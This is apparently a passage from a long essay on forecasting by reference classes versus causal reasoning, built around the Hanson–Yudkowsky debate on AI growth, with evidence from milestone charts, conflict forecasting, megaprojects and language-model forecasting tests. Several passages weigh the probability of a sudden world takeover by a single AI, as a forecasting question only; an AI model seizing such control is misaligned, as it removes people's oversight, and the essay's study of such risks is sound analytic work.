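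Large errors hardly show on such a chart. As Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out, doubling or halving a value shifts its point only slightly. On an axis from ten years to ten billion, the shift is about a thirtieth of the axis. The same post accepts that technology changes faster than evolution and faster than it did thousands of years ago. That is clearly true even without the chart, but it doesn't imply that change is still accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann questioned whether it is, using the example of a person who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s. That person would have seen cars, aeroplanes, radio, antibiotics and nuclear weapons arrive, and it is far from obvious that anyone born later has seen more change.

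### Do separate lists help?

Kurzweil's defence was that 15 independent lists showed the same trend. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, replied that they weren't independent. One was Modis's own set of guesses. Another was Boyer's, which came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Both relied heavily on 12 of the other lists. The 15th list, which Kurzweil added, was the average of 13 of the others.

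The historian Andrey Korotayev found a better test. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, had compiled a list of his own at about the same time as Modis, without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources. The two lists differ a good deal. For the period from 400 million to 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, converted each wait into a rate of events per year and fitted

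$$y = \frac{C}{t^* - t}$$

where $t$ is the date and $t^*$ is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. Modis's list gave $C = 2.05$ and $t^* = 2029$, while Panov's gave about 1.9 and 2027. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. Korotayev had complained about how both men chose and dated their events, but this agreement persuaded him that the acceleration was real.

The agreement between the two real lists counts against one person's tastes as the explanation, but not against fading memory, which two strangers can share. In the made-up list, the wait is $a/2$, so the rate of events is $2/a$. This is Korotayev's equation with $C = 2$ and the rate becoming infinite in the present. The real lists both date from the early 2000s and give a constant near 2 and an end date within about 25 years of then. Lists written long ago could help tell the two explanations apart. If an encyclopaedia from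 1900 also shows milestones crowding together towards 1900, the crowding comes at least partly from the memory of the people who write lists.

World population is better evidence of past acceleration because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of what was important. Korotayev noted that von Foerster's population curve has the same form and nearly the same end date. But population growth began to fall away from that curve in the early 1970s, and Korotayev saw no reason to expect population to explode as the end date approached. He argued that the date when a fitted curve becomes infinite is roughly when the old pattern has to end, and that change in general had probably begun to slow decades earlier.

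### What happened to the milestone forecasts

The same milestones support opposite forecasts. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that one can read them as the run-up to a singularity or as the first half of an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, passes a midpoint and slows down. Modis fitted both and found that the S-curve fitted slightly better, though he later wrote that the data were too uncertain to take this seriously.

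| Forecast or count | Next milestone after the internet | The one after | The one after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 |
| S-curve | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 |
| Modis's 2026 list | 2023 (AI) | about 2050 | – |

The exponential curve also implied a new milestone every six days by 2022. About twenty years after publishing *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis observed in an update that none of the first three milestones the curve predicted had appeared. He still expected one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted AI as a milestone that had already arrived. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dated it to 2023 and moved bioengineering and nanotechnology to a new cluster around 2050.

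On this count the S-curve was ten years late and the exponential fourteen years early, so the S-curve did somewhat better. This is weak evidence for the S-curve, because the forecaster also decided when a milestone had happened. AI may well deserve a place on the list, but Modis split one expected cluster into two only after seeing what AI could do. He also changed the dates of much earlier milestones, and both the old and new lists give a smooth curve. In the old list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people tame fire 325,000 years ago. In the new one, fire comes first, 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* appears 300,000 years ago.

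In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's milestone chart and calculated that major innovations should soon be arriving very close together. Kurzweil replied in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) that extending a plot with two logarithmic axes isn't valid, and that only a plot with an ordinary time axis will do. He was right, because the present is infinitely far along a logarithmic axis of years before the present. This means the milestone chart gives no date for any future event, so the forecast of 2045 has to rest on Kurzweil's separate trends in computing power.

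### When the new case is unlike every member

Even a category with well-chosen members can be a poor guide to a new case that lies far outside it. In *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, one character says that anyone who has watched many humans sleep can predict that the next one will sleep for about eight hours, but should be less confident about a cat, and much less confident about an analogy between sleep and death.

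If humans are all they have seen, eight hours may still be their best guess for the cat, as another character replies. It is the margin of error that has to change. Suppose individuals typically differ from the average of their own species by $s$ hours, and species averages differ from the average for all mammals by $t$ hours. For a new human, the typical error is about $s$. For a new species it is about

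$$\sqrt{s^2 + 2t^2}$$

because both the humans' average and the cats' average may be far from the general one. If $s$ is 1 and $t$ is 4, the error is about one hour for a human and nearly six for a cat. Cats in fact sleep for twelve hours or more a day, so an error of that size is realistic.

Someone who has watched only humans can't estimate $t$, however closely the humans agree. Similarly, the fact that Hanson's three speedups are almost the same size on his fit doesn't justify a narrow forecast, because we can't infer from it how different a transition to a new kind of mind would be.

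The danger is that everyone will claim to be an exception, like the cat. In the dialogue, a software manager says that their project is unlike all the others. A forecaster can check such a claim by looking at past projects that differed in the same way. Suppose the manager's reason is that the team is using a new programming language. If past projects in new languages overran by 60%, and so did projects in familiar ones, the difference doesn't matter. If those in new languages overran by 120%, the difference does matter, but it is a reason to expect a larger overrun. If no past project used a new language, the class provides no evidence, and the forecaster has to consider what causes overruns. Planners' optimism is a large part of the cause, so the new language is a poor reason to treat the project as an exception.

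Even an enormous difference is harmless when the outcome doesn't depend on it. The moon differs from an apple far more than apples differ from one another, yet Isaac Newton put them in one category of falling bodies. He supposed that the pull of the Earth weakens with the square of the distance. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple is, so its acceleration should be

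$$\frac{9.8}{60^2} \approx 0.0027 \text{ metres per second squared}$$

and this matches the acceleration one can work out from the size and period of the moon's orbit. Size, material and distance from the orchard made no difference beyond what the law allowed for. But Newton could compare his prediction with the moon's known orbit, so he didn't have to take it on trust that the category stretched that far.

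### When the causes change

In "The Weak Inside View", a post of 18 November 2008 in his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky explained why he distrusted numerical forecasts about AI. When they met in Oxford, Hanson had proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth curves. This surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought his ideas about intelligence ought to produce numbers. Years earlier he had extrapolated computing power to predict when hardware would match the human brain. He gave that up when he realised the amount of hardware an AI needs depends on how well someone designs it.

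In Hanson and Yudkowsky, he divides forecasting problems into three kinds:

- If each part of the problem is precisely predictable, one can calculate an outcome that nobody has ever seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket.
- If the problem resembles many earlier ones with similar causes, and people tend to be too optimistic about it, one should go by how the earlier ones turned out and not adjust for reasons why this time is different.
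- If the problem is new and the underlying causes have changed, people will only argue about which past cases are similar. The best they can do is picture the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the support is lopsided. He called this the weak inside view.

*Model Combination and Adjustment* makes similar distinctions. It recommends relying on past cases for a textbook much like other textbooks, and on detailed knowledge for choosing a spaceship design. It says the right method for the third kind of problem is debated.

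Yudkowsky warned against "generalizing a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes", which means assuming that a pattern will continue after its causes change. In his example, Moore's law, the feature is the regular doubling, and its causes include the engineers who design the chips. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against someone who extended the graph to 2015, because the same sort of engineers would still be at work. But Kurzweil had extended his graphs past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. By then the designers might be machines that think a million times faster than people, and all the data come from designers who think at human speed. Yudkowsky expected progress to speed up, but he declined to say by how much, or even that it would stay exponential, since computing might quickly reach the limits of physics and then stop improving.

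A simple calculation shows why he was wise to leave out the numbers. Suppose each doubling takes $D$ years of thinking and $W$ years of waiting for factories and experiments. If the designers think $k$ times faster, the doubling time becomes

$$T = \frac{D}{k} + W$$

Take a doubling time of two years and a $k$ of one million. If half of the two years is waiting, the new doubling time is one year and about half a minute, so progress doubles in speed. If only a week is waiting, progress becomes about a hundred times faster. Designers who think faster might also find ways to wait less. Progress speeds up in every case, but how much depends on the waiting time, which the old data don't measure.

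Moore's law has also been less constant than its name suggests. Modis notes that the doubling time was one year in the original 1965 version and two years by 1975. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The trend continued despite this large change in one of its causes, because the industry kept adding researchers to offset the growing difficulty. A graph of the trend would have shown neither the growing difficulty nor the added researchers. The speed of a single processor followed a similar trend for decades but nearly stalled around 2004, mainly because faster chips ran too hot.

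S-curve forecasts can also fail when the causes of growth change. In 2005 Modis forecast that the share of people using the internet outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. He expected growth to then pause for about a decade, until poorer countries had the infrastructure to support more users. But cheap phones and mobile networks let people go online without a computer or a telephone line, and about two thirds of the world's population was online by 2023.

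### The same warning in economics

The economist Robert Lucas gave a similar warning, now known as the Lucas critique, in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). Governments used statistical models of the past to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relationships in those models depended on people's expectations, which a new policy would change.

The usual example is the link between inflation and unemployment. In a simple model,

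$$u = u^* - b\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $u$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is its normal level, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, and $b$ measures how strongly surprises affect hiring. Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, people always expect 2% inflation, and $b$ is 0.5. The records will show that unemployment falls to 3% whenever inflation reaches 6%. A government might conclude that it can keep unemployment at 3% by holding inflation at 6%. But people will come to expect 6%, the surprise will disappear, and unemployment will return to 5%. The old pattern was perfectly real, but it depended on people not expecting the higher inflation.

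Lucas and Yudkowsky both object to assuming that a pattern will continue after its causes change. Lucas wanted to replace such patterns with models built from things that a policy wouldn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology, which economists could estimate from data. The models that followed still have not reliably forecast better than simple statistical ones. Yudkowsky had no measured quantities for intelligence, so it was reasonable for him to predict only the direction of change, and for others to doubt anything more specific he said.

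His own best example of reasoning from causes had numbers in it. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, written six days after "The Weak Inside View", he described the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split others. If each split causes $k$ further splits on average, and $k$ is below 1, one split leads in the end to a total of

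$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

At $k = 0.9994$, a single split leads to about 1,700 splits in total before the reaction dies out. At $k = 1.0006$, the reaction keeps growing. Fermi's experiment reached this value, and its reaction doubled every two minutes. Fermi had calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Anyone who expected layer 57 to behave like the 56 before it would have been badly wrong.

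A commenter thought that this story favoured Hanson, because Fermi had an established model with definite predictions, and Hanson was the one offering such a model in the debate over AI. Another replied that Fermi's model described a precise mechanism and could be tested, whereas Hanson was extrapolating roughly from a few historical events. Each correctly identified a weakness in the side they opposed. Fermi's calculation, like the moon rocket, dealt with a problem whose parts are predictable, so it gives little support to looser reasoning about causes.

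### Hanson's replies

Hanson made his first reply before the objection was raised, when he warned readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception. In *Outside View of Singularity*, he compared these excuses to the claim that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies in the dotcom boom. He also thought people forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 35%.

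He also objected that stories about causes are untested. In the comments on "The Weak Inside View", he asked for the analysis that led Yudkowsky to expect hand-coded AI within a few decades, as a single machine suddenly able to take over the world. Yudkowsky had already conceded that he found it hard to think of a historical case in which a surface trend and a weak inside view had clashed. Yudkowsky later argued that people who reasoned from causes, such as Ted Nelson and Eric Drexler on the internet, had done better than those who said that such things never happen. But people remember Nelson and Drexler partly because they were right, so this comparison has the same fault in its choice of forecasters as the milestone charts have in their choice of events.

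Hanson's third reply was that he had never been very sure of the series. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern of growth transitions failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which he said would be only one or two bits of surprise. One bit is the surprise of a coin landing heads, and two bits is that of two heads in a row. This makes the warning about causes less damaging, because Hanson had already allowed for a good chance of a break.

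It also affects how to read his estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover by a single AI. Let $q$ be the chance that the series fails and $r$ the chance of such a takeover if it does. The overall chance is at least $q \times r$, so

$$r < \frac{0.01}{q}$$

If $q$ is a quarter, $r$ must be below 4%, and if $q$ is a half, $r$ must be below 2%. Hanson must therefore have thought a takeover very unlikely even if his pattern broke. His reasons for thinking so, such as the way innovations leak, could not depend on the series.

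### When each side is right

Hanson's advice works well when the supposed exception doesn't change what caused the old outcomes. In the dotcom boom, the internet changed how companies sold things, but a share was still worth roughly the profits its owner could expect, so the old rules about share prices still applied. The advice is also sound when people have given the same excuse many times before, because we can then count how often it was true.

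Yudkowsky's advice is better when someone can name the cause that produced a pattern and show that it is about to change far more than it ever has, and when every plausible account of what follows points in the same direction. The case of chip designers who think a million times faster comes close to this standard, so the forecast of faster progress is fairly strong. A takeover by one AI doesn't meet it, because the plausible accounts disagree about how fast rivals could copy an advance. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls the sudden rise of one AI a weak, qualitative prediction. It is qualitative, but he expects too much of the method here because the support for the prediction isn't lopsided.

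The growth transitions are a harder case, because each one was a change of causes. If the speedups were still all about the same size, the pattern has already held through the kind of change Yudkowsky warned about, and it might hold through another. But this argument is only as strong as the evidence that the sizes match. Yudkowsky also asked why the transitions had been similar and whether the same causes were still operating. Without answers, it is hard to tell whether the similarity is a regularity or a coincidence among three numbers.

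### A list of checks

These questions catch most over-stretched categories, and the answers for Hanson's growth transitions are mixed.

1. Would someone who didn't know the pattern have chosen the same members? Farming and industry do well, because Hanson included them for their effect on measured growth, and he left out the burst of Palaeolithic tools for lack of such an effect. Animal brains do badly, since he measured them in different units and added them knowing what came later.
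2. Does the pattern survive if one splits a member or changes its date? It does not. The forecast for the next doubling time changes greatly if one splits the Industrial Revolution in two or uses DeLong's later figures for early humans.
3. Does the new case differ in a way that affects the outcome, and do the members vary in that respect? Foragers, farmers and factory workers all needed many years to raise and train a new worker, while software can be copied in minutes. No member shows how much this matters, so forecasts of the speed of growth and of who gains from it need much wider margins.
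4. Are the causes of the pattern still at work? People did the inventing in both farming and industry, at human speed. Advanced AI would change that, though the earlier transitions also changed some of the causes of growth.
5. Do the plausible accounts of the causes agree? Most of them allow that machines able to do nearly all human work could speed up growth. They disagree about whether output would double in weeks or in years, and about whether the gains would spread.
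6. What result would count against the forecast? A quiet decade hardly would, because Hanson's dates for the next transition were so loose. But his doubling time of a week to a month is easy to test once a transition comes. If the world economy speeds up and settles into doubling every five years, the forecast will have failed, even though growth will be three times as fast as before.

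## How accurate forecasts from similar cases have been

Hanson trusted the outside view partly because it had done well in psychological research. Yudkowsky accepted those results but doubted that they applied to AI. Some of the research is about how people recall one past case and not another, and the rest is about whether forecasts from past cases are accurate.

### How people find past cases

In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), the psychologists Gick and Holyoak gave University of Michigan students a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would do nothing. The best answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of students found it without help.

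Some students first read about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large army but not under small groups, so the general sends small groups down many roads at once. In the first experiment, the researchers suggested using the story as a hint. All ten students who read it found the matching solution, while none of the ten students without a story did.

Students did much worse when nobody mentioned that the story was relevant. In a later experiment, they memorised it along with two irrelevant stories and then tried the puzzle. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it (92%), compared with three of the 15 who were told nothing (20%). Probably only one of those three had used the story. Both groups remembered the fortress story equally well, but most of the students who got no hint didn't think of it because it was about soldiers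 and the puzzle was about medicine.

These were small groups working on a single puzzle, but Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, found the same benefit from a hint. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) noted that several other studies had also found people much less likely to apply a solution from one field to another that looks different. But when Christensen and Schunn (2005) let people get stuck on a problem before showing them a helpful analogy, many used it without being prompted.

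A forecaster who waits for precedents to come to mind will therefore mostly think of ones that look like the new event. Grouping AI with farming takes a deliberate search. Comparing the members of the category with one another also helps. Gick and Holyoak (1983) found that people who had compared two stories with the same underlying solution were more likely to apply it to a new problem.

The 1980 experiments also showed that a precedent can do harm. In one version of the story, the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Of the students who read it, 80% suggested cutting or pushing a path through to the tumour, although the puzzle ruled out operating, compared with 43% of the other students. Even the helpful story, about the divided army, narrowed people's thinking. In one experiment, students who had read it came up with 1.2 other ideas on average, compared with 2.1 for students without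 a story. A forecaster with one vivid precedent may likewise stop considering other outcomes.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether resemblances that shouldn't matter affect people's decisions. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. Gilovich then gave 42 political science students an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour. One version contained reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and another of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response, though the strategic situation was the same in both.

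*Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2025) reports experiments in which Americans had more confidence in a leader's foreign policy decisions when the leader appealed to a historical analogy. People's confidence in a comparison is therefore poor evidence that the comparison is good.

### Predicting how conflicts end

American environmental officials once approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with a single port, Milford Haven in Wales. Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show whether it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a way to stop experts from settling on the first case that supports their view.

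Researchers sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that were already over. The conflicts included a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a stand-off between two countries over a dam. Each description came with a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed as many similar conflicts as they could, rated how similar each was from 0 to 10, and matched each one's ending to an outcome on the list. The researchers then took the ending of the most similar conflict as that expert's forecast.

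| Source of the forecast | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Most similar past conflict | 97 | 46% |
| – expert knew only one | 53 | 38% |
| – expert knew two or more | 44 | 56% |
| – expert knew two or more and had direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The percentages are averages over the eight conflicts. Part of the gain came from using a rule instead of the experts' judgment to choose the final forecast. After listing their analogies, the experts also made their own forecasts, and 42% of these were right. In 22 cases, an expert chose an outcome that none of their analogies supported. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

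Experience and confidence were poor predictors of accuracy. Green and Armstrong found that experts with at least five years in conflict management gained slightly less from the method than those with less experience. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports that experts' unaided forecasts were little better than 169 forecasts by novices. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts were right in 28% of the forecasts they felt confident about and 41% of those they didn't.

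The overall result is encouraging but uncertain, because the sample was only eight conflicts and accuracy varied widely among them. The method was right 92% of the time about the dam but only 8% of the time about the takeover. In the nurses' dispute, unaided experts were right 73% of the time, compared with 57% for experts using the method. The researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and experts who could think of two similar conflicts may have differed from the rest in other ways. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts.

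In his thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green compared structured analogies with simulated interaction, in which people role-play the parties to a conflict and the outcome becomes the forecast. Analogies were right 45% of the time and role-play 62%. Role-play is a kind of inside view, since it works through the particular case, so its success goes against any general rule that forecasters should ignore the details. But it works because people can imagine being an angry nurse or a company director. Nobody knows how to play an AI that redesigns itself, so this method probably doesn't extend to Yudkowsky's scenario.

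### One case or several

McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* reports that the head of a large film studio said he usually forecast a film's revenue from one earlier film and had never used more than two. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) tested whether a larger set of past cases would give more accurate forecasts.

Their first test was with private-equity investors, who buy companies and aim to sell them at a profit. A reference class of similar investments gave better results than the few that came to the investors' minds. McKinsey Quarterly seems to describe the same experiment. The investors first forecast the return on a current deal by working through its details, with a median forecast of about 50% a year. They then listed categories of similar investments and saw that their forecast was more than double the return on the closest ones. Simple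 Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* reports a smaller gap, with investors expecting their own deals to return 50% more than similar ones. Both accounts describe clear optimism, but if the deal was still under way, the experiment compared the forecast with other deals and not with the final result.

The second test was on film revenue, using a method called similarity-based forecasting. People rate how much a new film resembles each of a set of past films, and a simple formula combines the ratings with the past revenues. In its plainest form, the forecast is

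$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $y_i$ is the revenue of past film $i$ and $s_i$ is its similarity rating. Suppose three past films earned $40 million, $100 million and $250 million, and people rate their similarity to the new one at 8, 5 and 2. The forecast is

$$\frac{8\times 40 + 5\times 100 + 2\times 250}{15} = 88$$

or $88 million. The studio head, using only the closest film, would have said $40 million. Lovallo and colleagues found that their method forecast revenue better than regression models, the usual statistical approach.

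Using several past cases doesn't always help. A 1993 marketing study used them to forecast sales of two products during promotions, and the forecasts were no more accurate than an experienced buyer's. The conflict study also tested four ways of combining all 210 analogies. The resulting forecasts were right 39% or 40% of the time, compared with 46% for forecasts based on each expert's closest analogy.

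The type of outcome may explain the difference. Revenue is a quantity, so the average of a past film that earned unusually much and one that earned unusually little can be close to right. But a strike either happens or it doesn't, so two poor analogies cannot average out to a good answer. If so, pooling distant cases should work better for Hanson's forecast of how fast the economy will grow than for his forecast of whether a single AI will take over.

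Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, recommend using several past cases when managers don't understand what causes success. They imagine McDonald's deciding how to respond to public concern about obesity. Its own history would be little help, so they suggest looking at the gambling, tobacco, firearms, soft drink and baked goods industries, which also had to defend products that people saw as harmful. This is very close to Hanson's method, because the industries have little in common apart from the feature that matters. But the example is invented, and they don't test whether a forecast from those industries would be accurate.

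### Forecasting tournaments

The largest body of evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics, and the organisers scored them with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who says 90% for events that all happen scores 0.01.

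"Developing Expert Political Judgment" (2016), by Welton Chang and three colleagues, reports that forecasters randomly assigned to less than an hour of training scored between 6% and 11% better each year than an untrained group. The course taught forecasters to look for reference classes, but it also covered other habits, such as updating on news and learning from mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that the course as a whole worked, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using reference classes.

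The evidence specifically about reference classes comes from forecasters' written explanations. Forecasters who mentioned reference classes tended to be more accurate, but this is only a correlation. Careful people may both mention reference classes and forecast well for other reasons, and questions with an obvious reference class may be easier.

Base rates might also help just by making people less sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a study of about 2,000 national security officials. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgement. This lesson requires no past cases, so it is easy to apply to an unprecedented event, and it holds for low probabilities as well as high ones. Hanson's estimate of less than 1% for a sudden takeover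 by one AI is very confident, so these results are a reason to raise it.

### Large building projects

Governments have used reference classes most systematically to forecast construction costs. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford, developed the method from Kahneman and Tversky's work. It adjusts a new project's forecast based on how far similar finished projects differed from their original forecasts.

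strategy+business' *Looking Outside* describes how a researcher used this method on a planned railway called the A-Train, at the request of a possible investor. He started with 475 transport projects and chose 62 comparable railways. In 53 of the 62, the planners had expected too many passengers, and the average forecast was 69% higher than the number who came. If the A-Train was typical, its ridership would be

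$$\frac{1}{1.69} \approx 59\%$$

of the figure in the plan.

The method was used early on, in 2004, to forecast the cost of a proposed Edinburgh tram line. The promoters expected the line to cost £320 million, including an allowance for unforeseen costs. According to the forecast, which was based on past rail projects, the city needed a budget of about £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within it. The shortened line that opened in 2014 combined parts of two planned routes and cost £776 million. The comparison is inexact because the forecast was for a different line, but using the reference class moved the estimate in the right direction, though not nearly far enough.

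One project isn't enough to show how accurate the method is. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested it more broadly, using records from completed projects. They compared reference classes with standard methods that forecast from a project's own details and progress, and found that reference classes gave the most accurate forecasts of both cost and time.

Students' predictions about their homework follow a similar pattern. In 1994, Roger Buehler and two colleagues asked 123 people when they would finish a computer assignment. Most were too optimistic. Green and Armstrong report that people who had first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic, especially if they also described how those tasks related to the assignment. People who recalled similar tasks were twice as likely as the others to finish by the time they had predicted.

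The method works in these cases because planners' optimism and the temptation to lower estimates to get projects approved are stable causes of error. The forecaster can therefore measure the usual error and remove it.

Managers often resist this correction by saying that their project is unlike any other. In "So You Think Projects Are Unique?", Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 219 projects and found that the more unusual managers thought their project was, the worse it tended to perform. They argue that people who believe a project is unique don't bother to learn from others, and that most such projects have precedents in another city or industry. The finding supports Hanson's warning about people who claim to be exceptions. But some projects really are more unusual than others and may perform worse because they are harder. The correlation doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

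### Language models as forecasters

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether language models forecast better when reminded to use past events. Such a reminder might help a great deal, because the models were trained on accounts of far more events than any expert could recall. Four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after their training data ended. The researchers compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts that added advice or instructions.

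| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Reason with frequencies | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

The models' average score was about 0.216, so starting from the base rate improved it by roughly 5%. This is close to the effect of training on human forecasters, but it could easily be chance. Among 37 prompts, a few will seem to help even if none does, and no improvement was statistically significant after Schoenegger and colleagues allowed for the number of prompts tested. The prompt for Bayesian reasoning clearly made forecasts worse. It also produced the most extreme forecasts, averaging 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. In a second study, which added the reasoning models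 o1 and o1-mini and combined several pieces of advice in one prompt, no prompt gave a reliable improvement.

Base rates could do little to improve forecasts on many of the questions. One was whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher on 15 December than a week earlier. The historical frequency for such a question is close to 50%, which is what someone with no information would guess. The models are also old now, and newer ones may use past cases better without being prompted to.

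Longer reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, asked seven models 45 questions and varied how long they reasoned. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on questions where it was hard to know which evidence to trust, but did no harm on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in capable medium-sized models, weaker in the two most advanced models, and absent or reversed in the two least capable.

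These results fit Hanson's warning that errors build up over a long chain of argument. But only one of the four kinds of difficult question was about forecasting one-off events. The others included moral dilemmas, where it is much less clear what makes an answer accurate. Bogdan also compared different lengths of reasoning and did not compare reasoning from past cases with reasoning from causes.

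It would be useful to test models on past events that had no precedent when they happened, such as the arrival of railways. But if a model's training data covers modern history, it includes the outcomes of those events. Researchers could avoid this by training a model only on text from before the event, though there is much less old text available.

### Railways and the space programme

In the early 1960s, a group of historians tried to forecast the social effects of space exploration from one distant precedent, the American railway. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences had a NASA grant to study those effects. The historian Bruce Mazlish brought together specialists on American railways and edited their essays as *The Railroad and the Space Program: An Exploration in Historical Analogy* (1965). The group chose the railway because it had also been a large, expensive new form of transport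 that opened up new territory and excited the public. It had affected business, politics and literature as well as travel.

Mazlish drew several general conclusions about inventions on this scale. One was that no single invention has an overwhelming effect on the economy. He based this partly on the work of Robert Fogel, an economic historian who contributed to the book. Fogel had estimated that relying on canals and wagons instead of railways would have reduced US national output in 1890 by at most around 5%. Mazlish also concluded that a great invention helps some places and activities while harming others, that its effects change as it develops, and that they depend on the character of the country that adopts it.

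These conclusions have held up. The world's space industry earned about $600 billion in 2024, around half a per cent of world output. The effects of spaceflight have come in stages, first through national prestige and later through satellites for weather forecasting, communication and navigation. But the conclusions would be true of almost any major invention, so their success is weak evidence for the analogy. The book gave no dates or probabilities. A reader in 1965 would not have learned from it that people would stop going to the moon in 1972, or that hundreds of millions of drivers would navigate by satellite.

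A more specific forecast based on the railway would probably have been wrong. Railways carried freight overland for about a tenth of what wagons charged, so farmers and manufacturers soon had good reason to use them, and settlers followed. Carrying things into orbit remained extremely expensive for half a century, and nobody settled in space. By Hesse's and Bartha's standards for analogies, the comparison was weak because spaceflight lacked the cheap transport that had produced most of the railway's effects. The historians could see in 1965 that spaceflight wasn't cheap, but they couldn't use the railway to forecast whether it would become so.

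Mazlish's group knew their precedent in far more depth than Hanson could know prehistoric farming, but still produced mostly safe generalisations. Hanson's bolder forecast, a doubling time of a week or two, could turn out to be plainly wrong, which makes it more useful than a claim that the effects will be complex.

### From frequent events to rare ones

Apart from the space study, nearly all of this evidence concerns events with close precedents, such as films, strikes and railways, and the outcomes were usually known within a few years. The same kind of test would be very hard to run on unprecedented events. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in accuracy as large as the one in the conflict study, from 32% to 46%, researchers would need about 190 independent forecasts from each method, but Hanson's category has only three or four members.

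The findings about people's weaknesses probably do apply to forecasts about advanced AI. People miss useful cases that look different, react to irrelevant resemblances and feel too certain, and there is no reason to expect them to do better when the event is rarer and they get no feedback. Some of the remedies therefore make sense here too. Several people can list past cases separately before anyone makes a forecast, and agree in advance on the rule for turning the cases into a number. Without a rule, people tend to override their own evidence, as the experts did in the conflict study.

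Neither the measured gains in accuracy nor the corrections transfer to growth transitions. Flyvbjerg can reduce a rail passenger forecast because he knows how wrong 62 earlier ones were. No one has a record of 62 forecasts of growth transitions, or any reason to think that they would all err in the same direction. Even if past transitions were perfectly comparable, there would be too few to estimate a rate precisely. With 53 overestimates in 62 railways, the true rate of overestimation is probably between 74% and 93%. If something happened in three out of three past transitions, its true rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 100%.

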